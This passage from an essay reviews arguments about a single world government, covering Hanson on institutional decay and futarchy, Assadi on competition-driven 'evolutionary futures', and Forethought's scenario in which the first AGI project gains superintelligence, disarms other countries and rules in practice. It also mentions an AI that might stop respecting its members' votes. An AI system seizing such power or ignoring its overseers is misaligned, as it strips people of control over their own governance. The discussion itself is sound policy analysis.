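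Outsiders also contribute to reforms that seem purely domestic. Armstrong would set popular revolutions aside, because he expects that a world tyranny with mass surveillance could prevent them. He suggests studying how governments changed from the inside, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin and Britain did in the nineteenth century. His first impression is that dictatorships aren't very stable, and that severe turns for the worse become unlikely after the first few generations of leaders. But he wonders whether Britain would have become more democratic without the example of revolutionary France. The same doubt applies to China, because Deng Xiaoping visited Japan and Singapore in the autumn of 1978, shortly before his economic reforms began, and saw how far ahead they were. Foreign influence therefore remains even when revolutions are excluded, and Armstrong is right to want people to hold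 the lessons of history quite weakly.

### Decay, and the opposite danger

Robin Hanson worries that a world government would gradually stop working. In *Will World Government Rot?* (2021), he observes that some systems decay with age while others keep improving. Programmers add features to software haphazardly, until its parts depend on each other so much that every further change is difficult. Tidying it up helps for a while, but they almost always end up replacing it. Legal systems also become more tangled, and empires rise and fall. By contrast, industries with many firms keep innovating, and the Earth's biosphere has kept accumulating innovations even though individual organisms age and die. Hanson asks which kind of system global governance resembles, but leaves the question open.

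Some of Hanson's evidence is weaker than it looks. The research he cites on firms found that their chance of dying doesn't seem to depend on their age. He takes the slower growth of older firms as evidence that they rot, but a company that already sells soap to every household in the country will grow slowly however well its managers run it. In 2023 he added a paper by Marten Scheffer and colleagues on how premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged. But neighbours conquered many premodern states, and a singleton would have no neighbours.

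Still, firms and empires have decayed while surrounded by rivals, so decay doesn't require a lack of alternatives. It seems reasonable to expect some decay in a singleton too. We can infer much less from this evidence about what would happen next. When Kodak failed to adapt to digital cameras, people bought cameras from other companies, and photography kept improving. An industry can improve while its firms decay because better firms take over from worse ones. In a singleton, there would be no other government to take over.

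A singleton might be able to renew itself in some ways. A company can replace its payroll software without a competitor forcing it to, because the managers who make the decision aren't part of the software. Hanson mentions that the emperor Justinian had the Roman legal code simplified and restructured, and a world government could do the same with its tax code. It would have more trouble if the decay had spread to the people who decide when to make such changes. Hanson also asks whether it would be enough to keep global institutions simple and modular, so that few parts depend on each other. This might stop one bad ministry from harming the rest, but it wouldn't help much if the central leadership were the problem.

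A commenter on *Singleton* suggests that a world government could avoid stagnation by exploring space, and that perhaps only a world government could afford to explore enough of it. But if the explorers settled within reach of Earth and became independent, the singleton would end, and that would be part of the reason the stagnation ended.

In a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson describes nearly the opposite danger. He has long promoted futarchy, a system in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. He thinks existing forms of government are too incompetent to manage the whole world for long, but that futarchy might be able to. The future could then depend on the goals people chose. Hanson imagines a world government whose goal is to preserve itself for as long as possible while keeping its residents pleased. It might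 prevent rivals from emerging while its residents lived comfortably and cultural change shrank humanity towards extinction.

No country is governed by futarchy, so Hanson has no direct evidence of how competent it would be. His fear that a very competent government would lead people to a comfortable extinction depends much more on the lack of alternatives than his worry about decay does. If such a government ruled only one country, people elsewhere could carry on. South Korean women had about 0.75 children each in 2024, far too few to keep the population from shrinking, while Israeli women had nearly three. A decaying world government might eventually break up into independent countries, but a competent one could prevent that.

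### Futures that nobody chose

Competition between governments prevents one government's mistake from becoming everyone's, but it can also lead to an outcome that none of them wants. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls such an outcome an "evolutionary future" and gives the spread of farming as a historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but farming could feed more people on the same land. When the two groups fought over territory, the farmers tended to win. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming, although most people would probably not have chosen this outcome.

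Something similar could happen with digital minds. If they competed for work and could easily copy and modify themselves, the ones that cared about nothing except work might crowd out the others. Assadi also mentions that settlers in space might lose out to rivals that used all their resources to claim more territory.

Assadi describes three conditions that could stop competition from deciding the outcome. The first is a world government, which could ban practices that give an advantage but that people don't want. The second is strong coordination between independent powers. The third is a strong advantage for defence over attack, so that a community could ignore its competitors without being conquered. Assadi suggests that the Andaman Islanders may once have been in this position, because farming peoples didn't have good enough ships to reach them.

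If an evolutionary future is unavoidable when all three of these conditions are missing, it is at least as likely as all three being missing. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance of no world government, a 60% chance of no strong coordination if there is no world government, and a 70% chance of no strong defensive advantage if both of those are missing, then for them the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 21%, leaving aside the chance of extinction. It could be higher because a world government might fail to stop the competition or might not last. Assadi points out that even a world government that survived for a million years would exist for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth can support life.

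A singleton is therefore not the only way out, though the second condition, strong coordination, can come close to being a singleton. Assadi admits that the line between a world government and strong coordination may be fuzzy. If independent states coordinated well enough to stop every harmful form of competition, Bostrom might well count them as a single agency. Strong defence is different because it would leave many independent societies in place and protect each from the others, though unfortunately it would protect the tyrannies too.

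Assadi's example of coordination without a ruler is the fishing community of Alanya, in Turkey. In the 1970s, its fishers limited the number of licences and divided the area into numbered spots. They drew lots for the starting spots, and each boat moved one spot along every day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. They enforced the rules themselves. This worked partly because a fisher could easily see when someone had taken his spot, whereas a government can hide a weapons laboratory. The fishers also lived under a Turkish state that would have stopped any of them from using armed force against the others.

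A commenter on *Singleton* imagines a global body that lacks sovereignty but can restrain dangerous research. The commenter's inspiration is the medieval Catholic Church, which collected tithes across Europe while kings there fought one another. Such a body would work only if the people in each country who care about survival could control those who don't, or if other countries could detect violations and help punish them. The commenter thinks the second arrangement is more likely to work with several powers than with two. That seems plausible, since if one of two powers broke the rules, only the other would be left to punish it.

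Even one independent competitor can matter a great deal. Suppose countries with 99% of the world's resources agree to a way of life that limits their economic growth to 1% a year, while a country with the other 1% refuses and grows by 3%. After about 234 years, its economy would be larger than all the others combined. The others could prevent this by conquering it or forcing it to comply while it was still small, but if it had a few well-hidden nuclear missiles, they might not dare to. In this example, going from no competitors to one changes the outcome more than going from one to fifty.

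Today's world doesn't seem to be heading quickly for such an outcome. Many countries restrict nuclear power, for instance, although Assadi thinks they might become more competitive if they didn't. He gives two reasons not to expect the freedom to make such choices to last. First, most people now live well above subsistence, but if economic growth eventually stopped and populations kept rising, they might have to give up anything that put them at a disadvantage. Second, technology now changes so fast that competition has little time to favour the institutions best suited to it, but competition would have enough time if technology stopped changing. So even if the world keeps two hundred independent governments, they may not always have as much freedom as they do now.

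### From great powers to one AI project

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how a singleton might emerge from today's great powers within a short time. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost all human work. Forethought, a research organization, argues as follows:

1. Whoever builds AGI first has to decide what it should obey, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board.
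2. If AGI then improves itself very quickly, the project will soon have superintelligence while nobody else does.
3. With this lead, the project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up.
4. It would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had set out to create one.

Forethought does not claim that this will happen. Whether it does depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, how much the project needs from outsiders and who runs it. A private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government starts out much stronger and could take over the company. Other countries might hold back a project led by one government by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment.

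The size of the lead also matters. Suppose two projects improve at the same rate, one is four months ahead, and their capabilities can be measured on a single scale. If capabilities double every four months, the leader will always be twice as capable as its rival, and a few rivals working together might match it. If capabilities double every week, the leader will be more than 100,000 times as capable, and an alliance of rivals would be useless. Weekly doubling would be harder to sustain, because training new models and building power stations take months or years.

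If a few projects stayed roughly level, today's great powers would be a fairly good guide to what came next. The weaker projects could ally against the strongest, or they could all agree not to compete, as a few firms might. With thousands of rival AIs, alliances would be harder to hold together, and Assadi's evolutionary future would be a bigger worry. With only one project at the top, no rival would be left to restrain it. But a thousand AIs that obeyed the same company would still be one power, so counting AIs could be misleading.

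Because the first project might end up in charge, Forethought tentatively argues that a coalition of democracies should run it. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Forethought thinks that a project including every country is less feasible, since the United States would have to give up a lot of power. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of having a strong leader or the army in charge. In the countries most likely to join the coalition, only 31% did.

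Forethought adds that most of the gain in moral diversity would come from avoiding a dictator. Going from one person in charge to a hundred million multiplies the number of people represented by ten eight times, while including the rest of humanity multiplies it by ten only about twice more. Oddly, this way of counting implies that replacing one dictator with a committee of ten would be as great an improvement as going from 800 million people represented to eight billion.

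A coalition's internal checks might also be weaker than those in today's alliances. In 1966, France withdrew its forces from NATO's military command and told American troops to leave the country. It could do this safely because it had its own army and nuclear weapons. Once a coalition's project had superintelligence, the members' armies might no longer matter, and their votes would count only as long as the AI respected them. If all the project's computers were in Nevada, the American government might be able to seize them before its partners could react.

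Choosing the members also involves a trade-off, because each important country that joins leaves one fewer outside to resist the coalition if it goes wrong. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines used to print the most advanced chips. If the Netherlands joined, it could help restrain the other members, but countries outside would lose one of their few ways to put pressure on the project.

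Forethought also wants the arrangement to be temporary, so that members can design a better one later with the help of advanced AI. It cites Intelsat as a precedent, an international satellite organization that began with an interim agreement in 1964. The United States had most of the votes at first and accepted a smaller share under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973. But other countries could build their own satellites, and the Soviet Union had set up a rival network. A government that controlled the only superintelligence would have much less reason to renegotiate. Intelsat is therefore encouraging evidence that countries can renegotiate an agreement when they have alternatives to it, but much weaker evidence that they could renegotiate one that might leave them without alternatives.

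Countries outside the coalition would have to rely on its promises even more than members would. Forethought worries that these countries might steal the AI or attack the project to stop it from ruling them, so it recommends offering them large benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. Assadi explains why such assurances are hard to give. Even if two countries agree on who would win a war, the weaker one may refuse to make concessions, because the stronger one could use them to demand more. One remedy he discusses is for each side to deposit a large sum of money that it loses if it breaks the agreement, but this works only if the project can't take the money back.

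Both sides could also build machines that enforce the agreement automatically. They would need to be sure that neither had tampered with the machines, and a 2015 programming contest showed how hard that can be. Contestants had to write software for checking whether an object was a nuclear warhead, and to hide a flaw in it from expert reviewers. The winning program could be made to accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead. A country using it could have claimed to dismantle weapons it had secretly kept.
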